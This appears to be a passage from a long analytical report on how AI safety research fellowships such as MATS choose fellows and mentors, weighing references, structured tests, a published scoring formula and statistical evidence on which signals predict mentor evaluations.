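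Chana suggested that people who pass on an opinion should explain how they know, when they found out and, ideally, who told them. An employer can then tell "I supervised her for six months" from "I hear she's great", and can see when two stories have the same origin. Chana didn't know how common these mistakes were, but thought they probably affected newcomers most.

A harder problem is that nobody knows the real figures for any referee. An employer who trusts a colleague's judgement is in effect guessing how often that colleague praises weak people. A record of past references would help a great deal. If the employer followed up 20 people whom the strict referee had praised, about eight would turn out to be strong, compared with about one in 20 for the generous referee.

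Few mentors could build up such a record soon. A MATS cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to the program's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, which found slightly higher scores for fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation. If each fellow had one mentor, the average mentor would need about 17 cohorts to supervise 20 people, and MATS reached its tenth in the summer of 2026.

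### A standard form for mentors

Organisations that spoke to Teichman suggested standard testimonials. Each fellow would leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication, independence and other qualities. An employer could then compare fellows who had worked with different mentors.

Training directors in emergency medicine have been trying to make recommendations work better for thirty years. In 1995 they introduced a standard letter to replace long narrative ones. Recruiters could interpret the new letters faster and agreed more about what they meant. But some writers altered the form, and others used the space for comments to advertise their hospital. In 2012 the designers limited comments to 250 words and replaced many of the adjectives on the form with comparisons to other students. In 2016 they moved the form online, where writers couldn't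 alter it and a central database kept every letter.

Generous marking was harder to stop. Hegarty and colleagues report that training helped, as did software that set each mark to the middle of the scale by default and warned writers who chose an extreme. But institutions still differ widely in how they mark, and researchers have found signs of bias by sex and race in parts of the letter. Only a few studies, mostly with small samples, have compared the letters with doctors' later performance. However, national data from 2025 show that strong letters are clearly linked to higher ratings during training and to completing it.

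AI safety would start at a disadvantage because most MATS mentors would write only one or two letters per cohort, and in emergency medicine, people who write few letters give higher marks on average than people who write many. Program directors trust letters from a group more than letters from an individual. MATS could therefore have each mentor write the testimonial with one of its research managers, who support fellows alongside their mentors and presumably get to know more fellows than a single mentor does.

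The form would also need a sensible standard of comparison. "Top 10 per cent of the fellows I have supervised" means nothing from a mentor who has supervised three. Mentors might do better to describe what the fellow did without help, such as choosing the question or finding the fault in an experiment. The 2022 version of the medical letter moved partly in this direction, with more items that measure students against a fixed standard and fewer that rank them against each other.

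Mentors would have to give some low marks, and they have little reason to. A mentor who marks honestly while others inflate their marks hurts their own fellow, and a fellowship wants its fellows to find jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people are likely to complete research fellowships in 2026. If nearly all of them had glowing testimonials, employers would soon discount mentors' praise as they do professors'. The medical evidence is mildly reassuring. Students with lower marks were more likely to miss out on a training place, but many still got one, and another study found that honest use of the scale probably didn't add to the risk. An AI safety employer with hundreds of applicants might be less willing to take someone with low marks.

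Finally, somebody would have to keep the testimonials and check a few years later how the fellows had turned out. In a small field, this could include rejected applicants, since they often do similar work elsewhere. MATS could start with its own alumni, though an outside body would have less reason to want a flattering result. Such checks aren't yet routine. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report on hiring needs had held up, Teichman replied that MATS hadn't explicitly assessed it, though his impression was that its main categories were still sound.

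Fellowships could also write references for good applicants they turn down. A MATS fellow proposed this in *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, after several rejections from other programs. Programs generally praised the applicant's profile in rejection emails, and the fellow wanted them to back up that praise with a letter. It would describe the applicant's strengths and weaknesses and explain why the program had no place for them. Other programs could then fast-track the application, and they could also find out if the letter was wrong.

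The fellow thought that only the big programs could start this, because a letter is of little use until other fellowships accept it. The letter would give a reference to people who don't yet know anyone senior. But whoever wrote it would have seen only an application and perhaps a test or an interview, which is far less than a mentor sees in three months. And if three programs pass on the same letter, the applicant still has only one reference.

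## The case for structured tests and supervised trials

Someone who has never worked with a senior researcher can't get a calibrated reference from one, however able they are. Supporters of structured selection would give every applicant the same tasks, mark the answers by the same rules, and have the best applicants work under a mentor for some months. The mentor then sees things that essays and medals don't show, such as how the person responds when an experiment has been failing for weeks. If all goes well, a previously unknown applicant has, after about three months, a finished project and a referee whom employers know.

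Three months of shared work is a much better guide than a test, but the tests come first because mentors don't have time to work with everyone who applies. MATS had 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 and could accept about 120. Giving every applicant an hour a week with a mentor for twelve weeks would take over 26,000 hours of mentors' time, compared with about 1,440 hours for those accepted.

The Singularity Institute's Visiting Fellows programme was a forerunner of today's supervised trials, but it used hardly any structured tests. MATS now uses both and has published an unusual amount about how they work.

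### From one mentor to a hundred

MATS started out nearly as informal as the institute. Course mentors recommended people in late 2021, and SERI interviewed them, then paid them for six weeks of part-time work at ten hours a week. They went through Evan Hubinger's reading list, and each wrote a post explaining and extending research that Hubinger had picked. Hubinger judged the posts and decided who went on to two months of research. SERI also published the posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and asked readers for feedback, even if only upvotes. Selection therefore relied on recommendations, writing and possibly upvotes, but applicants also did 60 hours of paid work on a set task, which the institute's early fellows never had to do.

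Anyone could apply to SERI's mentorship program from 2022. SERI (2022) asked each mentor to write questions that would identify people they would be happy to supervise. Successful applicants read for four weeks, spent two weeks on a "research sprint" to see whether they and the mentor suited each other, and then did eight weeks of research in Berkeley. SERI said it would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant".

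Salamon had argued the opposite in 2009, but the Singularity Institute lost very little when a visiting fellow proved unsuitable. An unsuitable MATS fellow took up a senior researcher's time, and MATS had only seven senior researchers.

MATS also paid its fellows. SERI thought that many potential researchers had the talent but lacked money, contacts or a tolerance for risk. In 2022 it offered $22,000 for completing the program. MATS is offering $19,200, plus free housing and food, for the twelve weeks of winter 2027. These terms make a trial affordable for people who could never have volunteered for months, as Muehlhauser did.

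The program has grown quickly since then. The sizes below come from MATS's *Summer 2022*; Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023); MATS's *Summer 2025*; and the MATS announcement for summer 2026.

| Summer | Fellows | Mentors | Applicants accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 31 | 7 | 33% |
| 2023 | 60 | 15 | 15% |
| 2025 | 98 | 57 | about 7% |
| 2026 | 120 | 100 | 5.7% |

The acceptance rates are less comparable than they look. The 2025 figure excludes people who dropped out partway through the application, and including them lowers it to 4.3 per cent. MATS also shortened its application for summer 2026. Completed applications rose from 1,296 in the previous round to 2,210, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* Some of the extra people may have applied because it was easy. Getting in was clearly much harder by 2025 than in 2022, but it is difficult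 to say whether it became harder still in 2026.

The number of mentors grew faster than the number of fellows, so the ratio fell from more than four fellows per mentor in 2022 to 1.2 in 2026. The attention each fellow gets may not have risen as much, because several mentors may now share a project, and some of them only join meetings when needed.

### Five offers from twelve interviews

Until 2026, applicants to MATS were in effect applying to individual mentors, who each chose separately. Rocket and colleagues report that in summer 2023 some mentors accepted nobody, in one case because no application was good enough, while others accepted up to 31 per cent of their applicants.

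*My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes the process from an applicant's perspective in 2024. The applicant could choose among 40 mentors, many of whom had their own written questions, and answered the questions of 13. Twelve mentors offered an interview, but only three of them were among those 13. Most interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and nine took place in one week. Five mentors made offers, including one whose questions the applicant hadn't had time to answer. The applicant spent 31 hours on the whole process and then took a different opportunity.

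Five mentors wanted this person and seven didn't. The mentors may have been looking for different things, since many of the conversations were about research ideas in the mentor's own area, and experience in that area seemed to matter a lot. Or half an hour may be too short to judge anyone reliably, and one case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Separate decisions do protect applicants from one person's mistake. If mentors judge independently, an applicant with a five in twelve chance of an offer from each interview has about an 80 per cent chance of at least one offer after three interviews (1 − (7/12)³). A central test that wrongly fails the same applicant shuts them out of every project.

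The drawback is the amount of reading. Suppose all 1,991 people who passed the first stage in summer 2026 had applied to five projects each, and each application took ten minutes to read (the five and the ten are invented figures). That would be about 1,660 hours of reading, or nearly 17 hours for each of 100 mentors. MATS let 804 people through to the mentors, which on the same assumptions reduces the reading to less than seven hours per mentor.

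MATS added a partial central review for the cohort before that one and made it the main filter in summer 2026.

### The procedure in 2026

Applicants to MATS first submit a general application to one or more tracks, which are broad areas such as theory or biosecurity. For the round that closed in September 2026, MATS asked for two answers of roughly 200 to 600 words, a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, and contact details for two referees. Applicants may not use AI to write any part of the application. In the summer round, MATS used an AI model to remove people who clearly fell short, and about 90 per cent passed this screen.

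In the next stage, the central assessment, applicants to MATS's empirical track take one or two standardised tests of coding and research taste. This track covers experiments on AI systems and attracts the most applicants. The coding test takes three to five hours. For some candidates, MATS also sends referees a form with its own questions instead of asking for a letter. This makes the answers easier to compare, though applicants still choose their referees.

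*My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), by someone who applied for the autumn cohort, describes the tests. The research taste test presented a fictional situation involving AI. The applicant had to suggest explanations and decide which to follow up first, apparently without becoming overconfident or being distracted by irrelevant details. The coding test involved writing good checks for a language model's output. The applicant found its instructions confusing and got in with a score of 435 out of 600, which looked low compared with the scores people had posted on Reddit.

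Only applicants on the empirical track take the tests, while those on other tracks go straight to choosing projects. In summer 2026, each empirical project could decide whether to use the research-taste test, and according to MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, about 394 of some 600 applicants at the last stage took it.

People who pass the central assessment apply to streams, each a research project or group of projects under one or more mentors. MATS compares this to approaching PhD supervisors. The autumn applicant wrote 14 answers for nine streams, about 4,500 words, and regretted not listening to MATS's advice that applying to more streams makes little difference.

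Mentors then read the applications to their own streams. They often interview applicants or set them a further task, then rank those they would like to supervise. Applicants rank the streams too, and MATS uses both sets of rankings to decide on offers. In the simplest case, mentors from two streams rank the same person first. That person goes to the stream they prefer, and the other stream's mentors move down their list.

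MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 804 applicants for summer 2026 reached the mentors, and 519 of them got at least an interview, a work test or a place on a ranking. Mentors ranked 189 of them, and MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

Eight of the nine streams rejected the autumn applicant. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, accepted them after a single 25-minute interview, mostly about a paper the team had sent the day before. The written answer seemed to have already convinced the interviewer. The application took 35 to 40 hours in total, slightly more than the applicant with twelve interviews had spent in 2024. Central tests save time for the people they eliminate, who never have to write the stream applications, but they don't seem to have made the process faster for those who succeed.

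### What the score does to outsiders

For the empirical track, MATS decided in summer 2026 who would reach the mentors mainly by a single score. An AI model marked each applicant's materials against a set of written criteria, and MATS combined the marks with a formula published in *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*:

score = 0.50 × m × R + 0.35 × T + 0.15 × S

R is research skills, T is technical execution and S is soft skills. The multiplier m depends on how close the applicant's experience is to the streams they want to join. It is 1.0 if the experience is directly relevant, 0.85 if it comes from an adjacent field and 0.60 if it is distant. Technical execution is a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50 per cent), software engineering (30 per cent) and mathematics (20 per cent).

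Real scores run from 0 to 4, but the arithmetic is easier to follow on a scale of ten. Take a strong mathematician who gets 5 for machine-learning engineering, 6 for software and 9 for mathematics. Their technical execution is 2.5 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 6.1. Suppose they also get 8 for research skills and 7 for soft skills. With directly relevant experience, their score is

0.50 × 8 + 0.35 × 6.1 + 0.15 × 7 = 7.2.

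If someone equally good at research did their work in an adjacent field, R counts as 6.8 instead of 8 and the score falls to 6.6. If they did it in a distant field, R counts as 4.8 and the score falls to 5.6.

The difference is very hard to make up. With a perfect 10 for research, the mathematician from a distant field would score 6.2, still below the 6.6 they would get with an 8 if they came from an adjacent field. A perfect 10 for technical execution instead would bring them to just under 7.0. To beat the 7.2 of an equally skilled insider without improving their research mark, they would need close to full marks for both technical execution and soft skills.

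A reasonable argument for the discount is that a fellow has about three months, and someone who spends the first month learning the basics will get less done. A mentor choosing between two equally good researchers would probably take the one who already knows the subject. The discount applies only to research skills, so an excellent programmer from a bank keeps full credit for programming.

But distant fields are an obvious place to look for the overlooked talent that MATS says it wants. To find it, a program could rank applicants from those fields separately, or give the multiplier less weight for applicants who had shown they learn fast. MATS chose the weights by judgement rather than by fitting them to data. It later compared the multipliers with the mentors' choices and found no reason to change them, but this shows only that the multipliers suit the mentors, who may also underrate outsiders.

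In *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, MATS reports that it let 14 people bypass the score because of very high marks on a coding test, and 133 because they looked like a good match for particular streams. Neel Nanda also runs a largely separate admissions process. Fourteen of Nanda's trainees failed the central assessment, and mentors ranked eight of them anyway. Nanda may value something the formula doesn't measure, or may have seen far more of these trainees' work than an application form can show. Either explanation is a good reason to keep more than one admissions route.

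### Who vouches for the mentors

A fellow's reference is only as reliable as the mentor who gives it, so choosing mentors well matters at least as much as choosing tests well. As MATS became better known, it had to start turning away would-be mentors. For winter 2024–25, it had 87 candidate mentors, who asked for a total of 223 fellows, but it expected to have about 80 places.

In 2023 the program's executives chose the mentors themselves. They considered how much a line of research might reduce the risk of catastrophe, how much the field would learn from trying it, and whether the candidate had supervised anyone before. They also backed some very different approaches in case the popular ones failed. But no small team can be expert in every branch of AI safety, which by then included abstract theory and government policy.

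For winter 2024–25, MATS therefore asked advisers. Its staff listed about 100 possible advisers and invited 30, 12 of whom took part. They came from research non-profits, AI companies, policy institutes and grantmakers. The advisers rated candidates in the areas they knew and suggested how many fellows each candidate should have, and MATS accounted for the advisers' confidence and conflicts of interest. Four advisers rated the typical candidate. As a rule, MATS accepted candidates who averaged at least 7 out of 10 and drew on those between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it suspected that its advisers shared biases.

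MATS calls the arrangement a "chain of trust", in which MATS staff choose advisers, advisers choose mentors, and mentors choose fellows. The chain therefore begins with the same kind of personal judgement that the Singularity Institute relied on. The MATS process is better organised, since four people's ratings and a numerical threshold leave less to one person's taste. At first MATS kept its advisers anonymous so that they would be frank. A LessWrong reader objected that outsiders could not check the chain, and MATS later published some of the names.

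The advisers can also affect which abilities count. If they prefer mentors who run experiments, those mentors will look for people who can do the same, and a gifted theorist may find no suitable stream to apply to, even if the tests are fair.

### A different trial for experienced people

Giving every applicant the same tests suits a program with thousands of young applicants better than one for established researchers. MATS (2026) has started a second fellowship, the MATS Residency, for up to 30 people a year who have a substantial body of work. Residents get 6 to 24 months to pursue their own research. According to the call for applications, MATS values the quality of past work above titles, credentials and formal publications, and welcomes people whose best work is confidential or unpublished.

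That would help people leaving AI companies that kept their work private, provided somebody can still find out what they did. After a first review, shortlisted candidates have an interview or do a paid work test, depending on their field. A biosecurity expert and a machine-learning engineer may have different assessments, and the judges have to decide how their results compare. This is manageable with so few places, but it would be very hard with 2,203 applicants and would give up much of what the main fellowship gained by testing people centrally.

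### Making a reputation in twelve weeks

Structured selection reduces the role of reputation at the start, but doesn't remove it. An unknown applicant with a good test score can rank above a well-connected one with a bad score. But both need two referees, and MATS tells applicants that the strongest candidates have credible references and a relevant track record. It suggests getting these by writing blog posts or joining an earlier program, such as the part-time research scheme SPAR. The autumn applicant had no machine-learning experience to list, but had three papers, one written with a well-known mathematician, and an internship at a large technology company.

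MATS gives many people a reputation. In 2025 it asked its alumni how the program had helped them, and 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. People could give more than one answer, and those who had done well were probably more likely to reply. Still, respondents mentioned benefits that make them look good to employers at least as often as benefits that make them better at the work.

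A reputation from MATS should count for more than one from a forum, because someone has watched the fellow work. Some mentors spend two or three hours a week with each fellow, but the promised minimum is one, so a reference may rest on as little as 12 hours of conversation, plus messages, drafts and results. MATS's research managers also follow most fellows from week to week, and may know more about how someone works than a busy mentor does.

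Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80 per cent of those who apply get one. Their mentor has to endorse them, and reviewers assess their work from the first twelve weeks without knowing whose it is. The extension partly addresses employers' doubts about three-month fellowships, since MATS expects fellows to manage with much less help during it. An employer should probably give considerably more weight to a reference written at the end of an extension than to one written after the first twelve weeks.

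The MATS waiting list shows how a program can give people of similar ability different reputations. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 189 people as worth supervising, and a third of them got no initial offer. The last person to get a place and the first to miss one were presumably about equally good. If the person who missed out never gets in, then a year later the other has a project, a referee and the name of a program that takes about one applicant in eighteen. An employer who knows only that one of them was a MATS fellow will think the gap between them is much wider than it was when MATS chose.

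## Which signals predict good work

References and test scores are useful to an employer only if people with good ones go on to do better work. Few AI safety organisations have published figures on this, but MATS has, for both references and tests.

They come from MATS (2026), a website of 31 short statistical studies of the program's applicants and fellows, dated 10 May 2026. The site is unsigned, but the author writes in the first person, had access to application files and recommends changes for the autumn 2026 round, so was evidently working with MATS. One study, MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, mentions that Sanyu prepared some of the data, and the MATS staff page lists Sanyu as running the application process. The site is best read as working notes. Its written conclusions sometimes contradict its tables, and the tables are safer to rely on.

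### Being chosen and being rated well

The two main outcomes studied were being chosen and being rated well. An applicant counts as chosen if the mentors of at least one stream ranked the applicant as someone they would supervise or, in the earlier cohorts, if the applicant got in. Being rated well means getting a high evaluation from a mentor during the program, based on the average of the mentor's marks for skill in the field, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission.

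A signal can predict who gets chosen without predicting who does well. If every mentor admired Oxford, an Oxford degree would predict very well how mentors rank applicants, even if Oxford graduates did no better work than anyone else.

At the time of this work, mentors had not yet evaluated MATS's tenth cohort (summer 2026), so all the evidence about performance comes from earlier cohorts, mostly the previous three.

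### What the referee's employer tells you

Mentors seem to value a referee from inside the field as much as other AI safety employers do. In summer 2026, 250 applicants named at least one referee at an AI safety organisation. Streams ranked 19.6 per cent of those applicants and 7.2 per cent of the others, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*.

That comparison is a little unfair to the others, because "everyone else" includes 412 people with no referee on file, largely because they dropped out or failed before MATS collected references. Streams ranked three of them. Without them, the figure for everyone else rises to 8.9 per cent, so people with an AI safety referee were still more than twice as likely to be ranked.

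The table shows these results alongside the MATS figures for mentor evaluations in the previous cohort. Applicants could have two referees, so some applicants are counted in more than one row.

| Referee's background | Ranked: with / without | Mentor score: with / without | Fellows with one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety organisation | 19.6% / 7.2% | 7.65 / 7.31 | 32 |
| Academic AI | 11.3% / 7.1% | 7.18 / 7.67 | 40 |
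| AI industry | 10.2% / 8.3% | 7.19 / 7.52 | 21 |
| Other academic science | 9.7% / 8.3% | 7.90 / 7.38 | 9 |
| Government or policy | 12.2% / 8.3% | 7.30 / 7.45 | 5 |
| Other industry | 4.4% / 9.2% | 7.15 / 7.46 | 5 |

(The author writes that government and policy referees go with a lower chance of being ranked. The table shows a higher one.)

Applicants with an academic AI referee were more likely to be chosen but scored lower afterwards. Those with an AI safety referee were more likely to be chosen and scored higher. Neither difference in scores is strong evidence. The middle half of that cohort's mentor scores ran from 6.75 to 8.25, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.1. With groups this small, luck alone would typically produce a gap of about a quarter of a point. The AI safety gap of 0.34 is not much bigger than that. The academic gap of 0.49 is about twice that quarter point,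 which would be stronger evidence if it were the only comparison. With seven kinds of referee, the chance that at least one looks this unusual by luck is around 30 per cent (1 − 0.95⁷, treating the comparisons as independent).

The author also asked whether the referee's background adds anything to what MATS already knew. Central reviewers had scored applicants for research independence, publication record, technical execution and AI safety motivation. Among the 59 fellows with complete data, these scores accounted for 18.3 per cent of the variation in mentor evaluations (R² = 0.183). Adding whether each fellow had an AI safety referee left R² at 0.183.

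So once someone had read the application properly, knowing where the referee worked was no help. But the author recorded only the referee's employer, and a lukewarm letter from an AI safety researcher counted the same as an ecstatic one. The figures therefore don't test calibrated references, because people who trust a colleague's word care about what the colleague said.

### A coding test that predicted admission

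For several cohorts, MATS gave applicants the same commercial coding test, CodeSignal. A statistic called AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the test predicted admission. It is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant who got in scored higher than a randomly chosen applicant who didn't. If two successful applicants scored 80 and 60 and two unsuccessful ones scored 70 and 50, the successful applicant has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so AUC is 0.75. A test that predicts no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

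The results below are from *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* by MATS. A correlation of 0 means that better coders got neither higher nor lower mentor scores.

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentor score | Fellows in the correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seventh | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| Eighth | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| Ninth | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

The test predicted quite well who got into MATS, but not who would impress a mentor. Each cohort is small, but the correlation between test scores and mentors' assessments averages about −0.09 across the three, with a margin of error from roughly −0.23 to +0.05, so small samples alone can't explain why it is so low.

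The author calls this a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That could be right, since a coding test may measure something fellows rarely need, particularly now that AI systems write so much code. But a test that works could produce the same figures.

### How admission can hide a useful test

Imagine 16 applicants. Each has a coding score and a research judgement score, both from 1 to 4, and every combination occurs once. The quality of an applicant's work is the sum of the two scores, so coding and judgement matter equally.

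A program with four places ranks the applicants by twice their coding score plus their judgement score. It takes the four people with at least 10 points:

- coding 4, judgement 4 (work of quality 8)
- coding 4, judgement 3 (quality 7)
- coding 4, judgement 2 (quality 6)
- coding 3, judgement 4 (quality 7)

| Coding score | Average quality, all 16 applicants | Average quality, the 4 admitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
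| 1 | 3.5 | none admitted |
| 2 | 4.5 | none admitted |
| 3 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 7 |

The correlation between coding score and quality is 0.71 among all 16 applicants but exactly 0 among the four the program admitted. The admitted applicant with the weaker coding score needed excellent judgement to get in, while the best coders could get in with less, and this cancels out the advantage of coding well among those admitted.

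Suppose the program sees only its own fellows, decides that the coding test is useless, and picks the four people with the best judgement instead. The average quality of the fellows' work then falls from 7 to 6.5.

Something like this may have happened at MATS. The author also compared coding scores with each of the four marks in a mentor evaluation. The correlation with commitment to the mission was negative in all three cohorts, at −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. This is probably because some committed people got in with modest coding scores, some superb coders got in with less commitment, and people with neither didn't get in. Being good at programming probably doesn't make people care less about AI safety.

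This doesn't show that the coding test works. If MATS had favoured applicants who scored well on a test that measured nothing useful, the correlation among the fellows it admitted would also be zero or slightly negative.

MATS used a composite score to decide which applicants reached the mentors in summer 2026. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the score's AUC for predicting who would be ranked was 0.82 across all applicants to the empirical track, but 0.68 among those who reached the mentors. The higher figure is partly circular, because most people with low scores never reached a mentor who could rank them.

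### Looking for a way round the problem

That summer, 14 people bypassed the central score because of very high coding marks, and streams ranked five of them. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares these 14 with the 14 lowest scorers among the regular entrants, none of whom got a ranking, and concludes that the strong coders "added clear value".

Those 14 regular entrants are a strange comparison group because they averaged 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the coders averaged 2.55. It makes more sense to compare the coders with everyone on the track who reached the mentors, a group that averaged 2.46. Streams ranked 36 per cent of the coders and 19 per cent of that group, but with only 14 coders the difference could be luck. If any of the coders became fellows, MATS will at least have a few mentor scores for people its usual formula would have excluded.

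MATS also has one measure it didn't design, a five-hour take-home test in research engineering. A stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI sends the test to promising applicants, and 87 people finished it. According to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, their results correlated at 0.15 with their coding scores and 0.05 with the central score, and both margins of error include zero. Two programming tests should correlate more strongly than 0.15, but these 87 people had already passed several rounds of selection, so the range of scores was narrow here too.

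### Publications, education and everything else

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines most of the application in one model per cohort. Each model includes the coding score, level of education, counts of the skills on the CV and, for the eighth and ninth cohorts, the central reviewers' scores. R² was 0.08 in the seventh cohort, 0.34 in the eighth and 0.26 in the ninth. The author writes that applications explain less than 25 per cent of the variation in every cohort, which is wrong for the eighth and ninth.

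The true figure may still be below 25 per cent. A model with many predictors and few people always fits partly by chance. The later models had roughly nine predictors, and the eighth cohort had 67 fellows. Nine random predictors would give an R² of about 0.14 in a cohort that size. The standard adjustment for chance fit lowers the three figures to about 0, 0.23 and 0.12.

Tested on their own, the central reviewers' four scores are the best predictors. Their R² was 0.16 in the eighth cohort and 0.18 in the ninth, or about 0.12 in both after the same adjustment. A single score with a correlation of 0.35 would also give an R² of about 0.12. Counts of skills that an AI model extracted from CVs had an R² of only 0.05 and 0.06. The author warns that this understates the value of the 2026 process, which uses those counts as inputs to fuller scores.

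It's less clear which of the reviewers' four scores best predicts good work. In the overview, the author calls publication record the most consistent signal. But in the detailed study of mentor scores, the author concludes that nothing predicts strongly in all three cohorts, and gives research independence as the example of a promising signal. Education was in every model, but the author doesn't name it as a useful predictor of mentor scores. This doesn't show that degrees are overrated, since all the fellows had been admitted, and those with less education presumably had other strengths.

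Past publications should be the best predictor of future ones. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* used application data to predict whether fellows in four cohorts would go on to publish. The author thinks the reviewers' score for past publications contributed most in the two later cohorts, where the AUCs were 0.78 and 0.75. But the models for the two earlier cohorts didn't have that score and did about as well, with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.76.

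These figures are also inflated, because the author tested each model on the same people used to build it. The eighth cohort's figure is based on 21 people and has a margin of error from 0.56 to 0.97. Fellows in the ninth cohort had only had about six months to publish, and 13 of 87 had done so.

For some newer signals, MATS has data only on who got chosen. The research taste test predicted this reasonably well. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found that streams ranked 47 per cent of the people whose answers exceeded expectations and 12 per cent of those whose answers fell below them. Another 24 people scored as well as the top group, but MATS had flagged them for misusing AI, and streams ranked only three of them. Results on the test barely correlated with the central score (0.03), so the test seems to measure something different.

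MATS also asked applicants to put AI risks in order and compared their answers with its own. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 15.1 per cent of applicants in the fifth that agreed most with MATS's order and 3.8 per cent in the fifth that agreed least. Having taken part in more kinds of AI safety activity made little difference to whether applicants were ranked. Agreeing with MATS about the risks may show that someone understands the subject, or only that they have spent time around people who hold the same views.

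### What a mentor's score measures

Mentor evaluations, on which all of this relies, are an imperfect measure of good work. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the four marks. This could be a halo effect, where a good impression in one respect raises the marks for everything else. Some of the overlap may be real, since people who are good at carrying out research may also know more about their field.

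Halo effects could favour insiders. Two of the four marks, for knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission, directly reward people who already belong to the community. A mentor who is pleased that a fellow has read all the right papers may also give them a higher mark for research. This could explain part of the small advantage for fellows with an AI safety referee and part of the gap for those with an academic referee.

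Other measures of success correlate only weakly with mentors' scores. Fellows write a research plan during the program, and reviewers grade it. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that the correlation between those grades and mentor scores fell from 0.23 in the seventh cohort to 0.06 in the ninth. The grades had practically no correlation with later publications. These measures may each capture a different aspect of good work, or some may be mostly noise.

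Noise in the mentor scores also makes good signals look weaker. If half of the variance in mentor scores were noise, a signal with a true correlation of 0.4 would have a measured correlation of about 0.28 (0.4 × √0.5).

It is also hard to tell whether MATS has become better at choosing people. The author saw no clear improvement when central reviewers began to help in the ninth cohort, and estimated that around 25 to 35 per cent of fellows scored at least 8 out of 10 throughout. The table in MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives 22, 33, 25 and 40 per cent for the sixth to ninth cohorts. The ninth did best, but its mentors were different and may have scored more generously.

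### What research on other jobs has found

Psychologists have studied hiring for about a century longer than MATS has existed, with far larger samples. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared estimates of how strongly common hiring methods correlate with job performance. The last column below uses the paper's newer figures to estimate roughly where the average hire's performance would fall among all applicants if an employer hired the top tenth on that method alone. The calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

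| Method | Estimate from 1998 | Newer estimate | Average hire does better than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 77% of applicants |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 76% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 72% |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 71% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 63% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 55% |

In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers by fixed rules. This predicts good work much better than an informal chat does, which matters in a field where a 25-minute conversation can decide who gets a place. The methods at the top of the table mostly test something close to the job itself. That gives some support to work trials, and to reading a candidate's research rather than looking up their degree.

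Results vary a lot between employers. Sackett and colleagues would expect a structured interview's correlation with job performance to fall below 0.18 in about one setting in ten. The equivalent figure for work samples is 0.21, so a work sample may be the safer choice even though its average is lower. In most of the jobs studied, the employer knows what good performance looks like. Nobody knows whether the figures hold for people who have to find new research questions.

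The newer estimates are lower largely because of the problem with the 16 applicants. Psychologists have long known that a test looks weaker among people an employer has already hired, and they used to raise their figures to correct for this. Sackett and colleagues found that these corrections were often far too large. About 80 per cent of the studies had tested current employees, whom the employer had usually hired by some method other than the test, so there was little to correct.

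MATS is in a different position because it used coding scores to choose its fellows. The simplest correction still wouldn't help much, because it scales up the observed correlation, and a correlation of zero would stay zero. MATS would need a correction that also accounts for everything else it used to choose people.

Sackett and colleagues' comparison has no figures for references, referrals or education, so it can't settle whether a colleague's recommendation or a degree predicts good work. Evidence on research students would be more relevant, but Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017), in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, noted that American biomedical PhD programs had long relied on letters, grades, tests and interviews without rigorously checking whether these predict success in research.

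Scores on the GRE, a standard American admissions test, didn't usefully predict which Vanderbilt University students would finish the PhD, publish more papers as first author or win a grant of their own, according to *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017). This result looks very much like the one for the coding test at MATS, and the same doubt applies, because the study could only follow students Vanderbilt had admitted.

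The best evidence on reference letters probably still comes from emergency medicine, though those letters follow a standard form and most references in AI safety don't.

### A study that could settle it

MATS could learn much more if it admitted some people by lottery. Before the draw, it would record every signal for everyone who had passed a basic screen, including test scores, education, what the referees wrote, and an expert's mark for each applicant's best piece of public writing. The author compared neither writing nor forum karma with mentor scores, so there is no evidence from MATS for or against judging candidates by their posts.

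A mentoring program for women moving into technology jobs offers a partial precedent. *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women* (2022) compares the mentors' own choice of mentees with random selection and with selection by algorithm. It also suggests that experienced mentors choose differently from new ones, so a study at MATS should record who chose each mentee.

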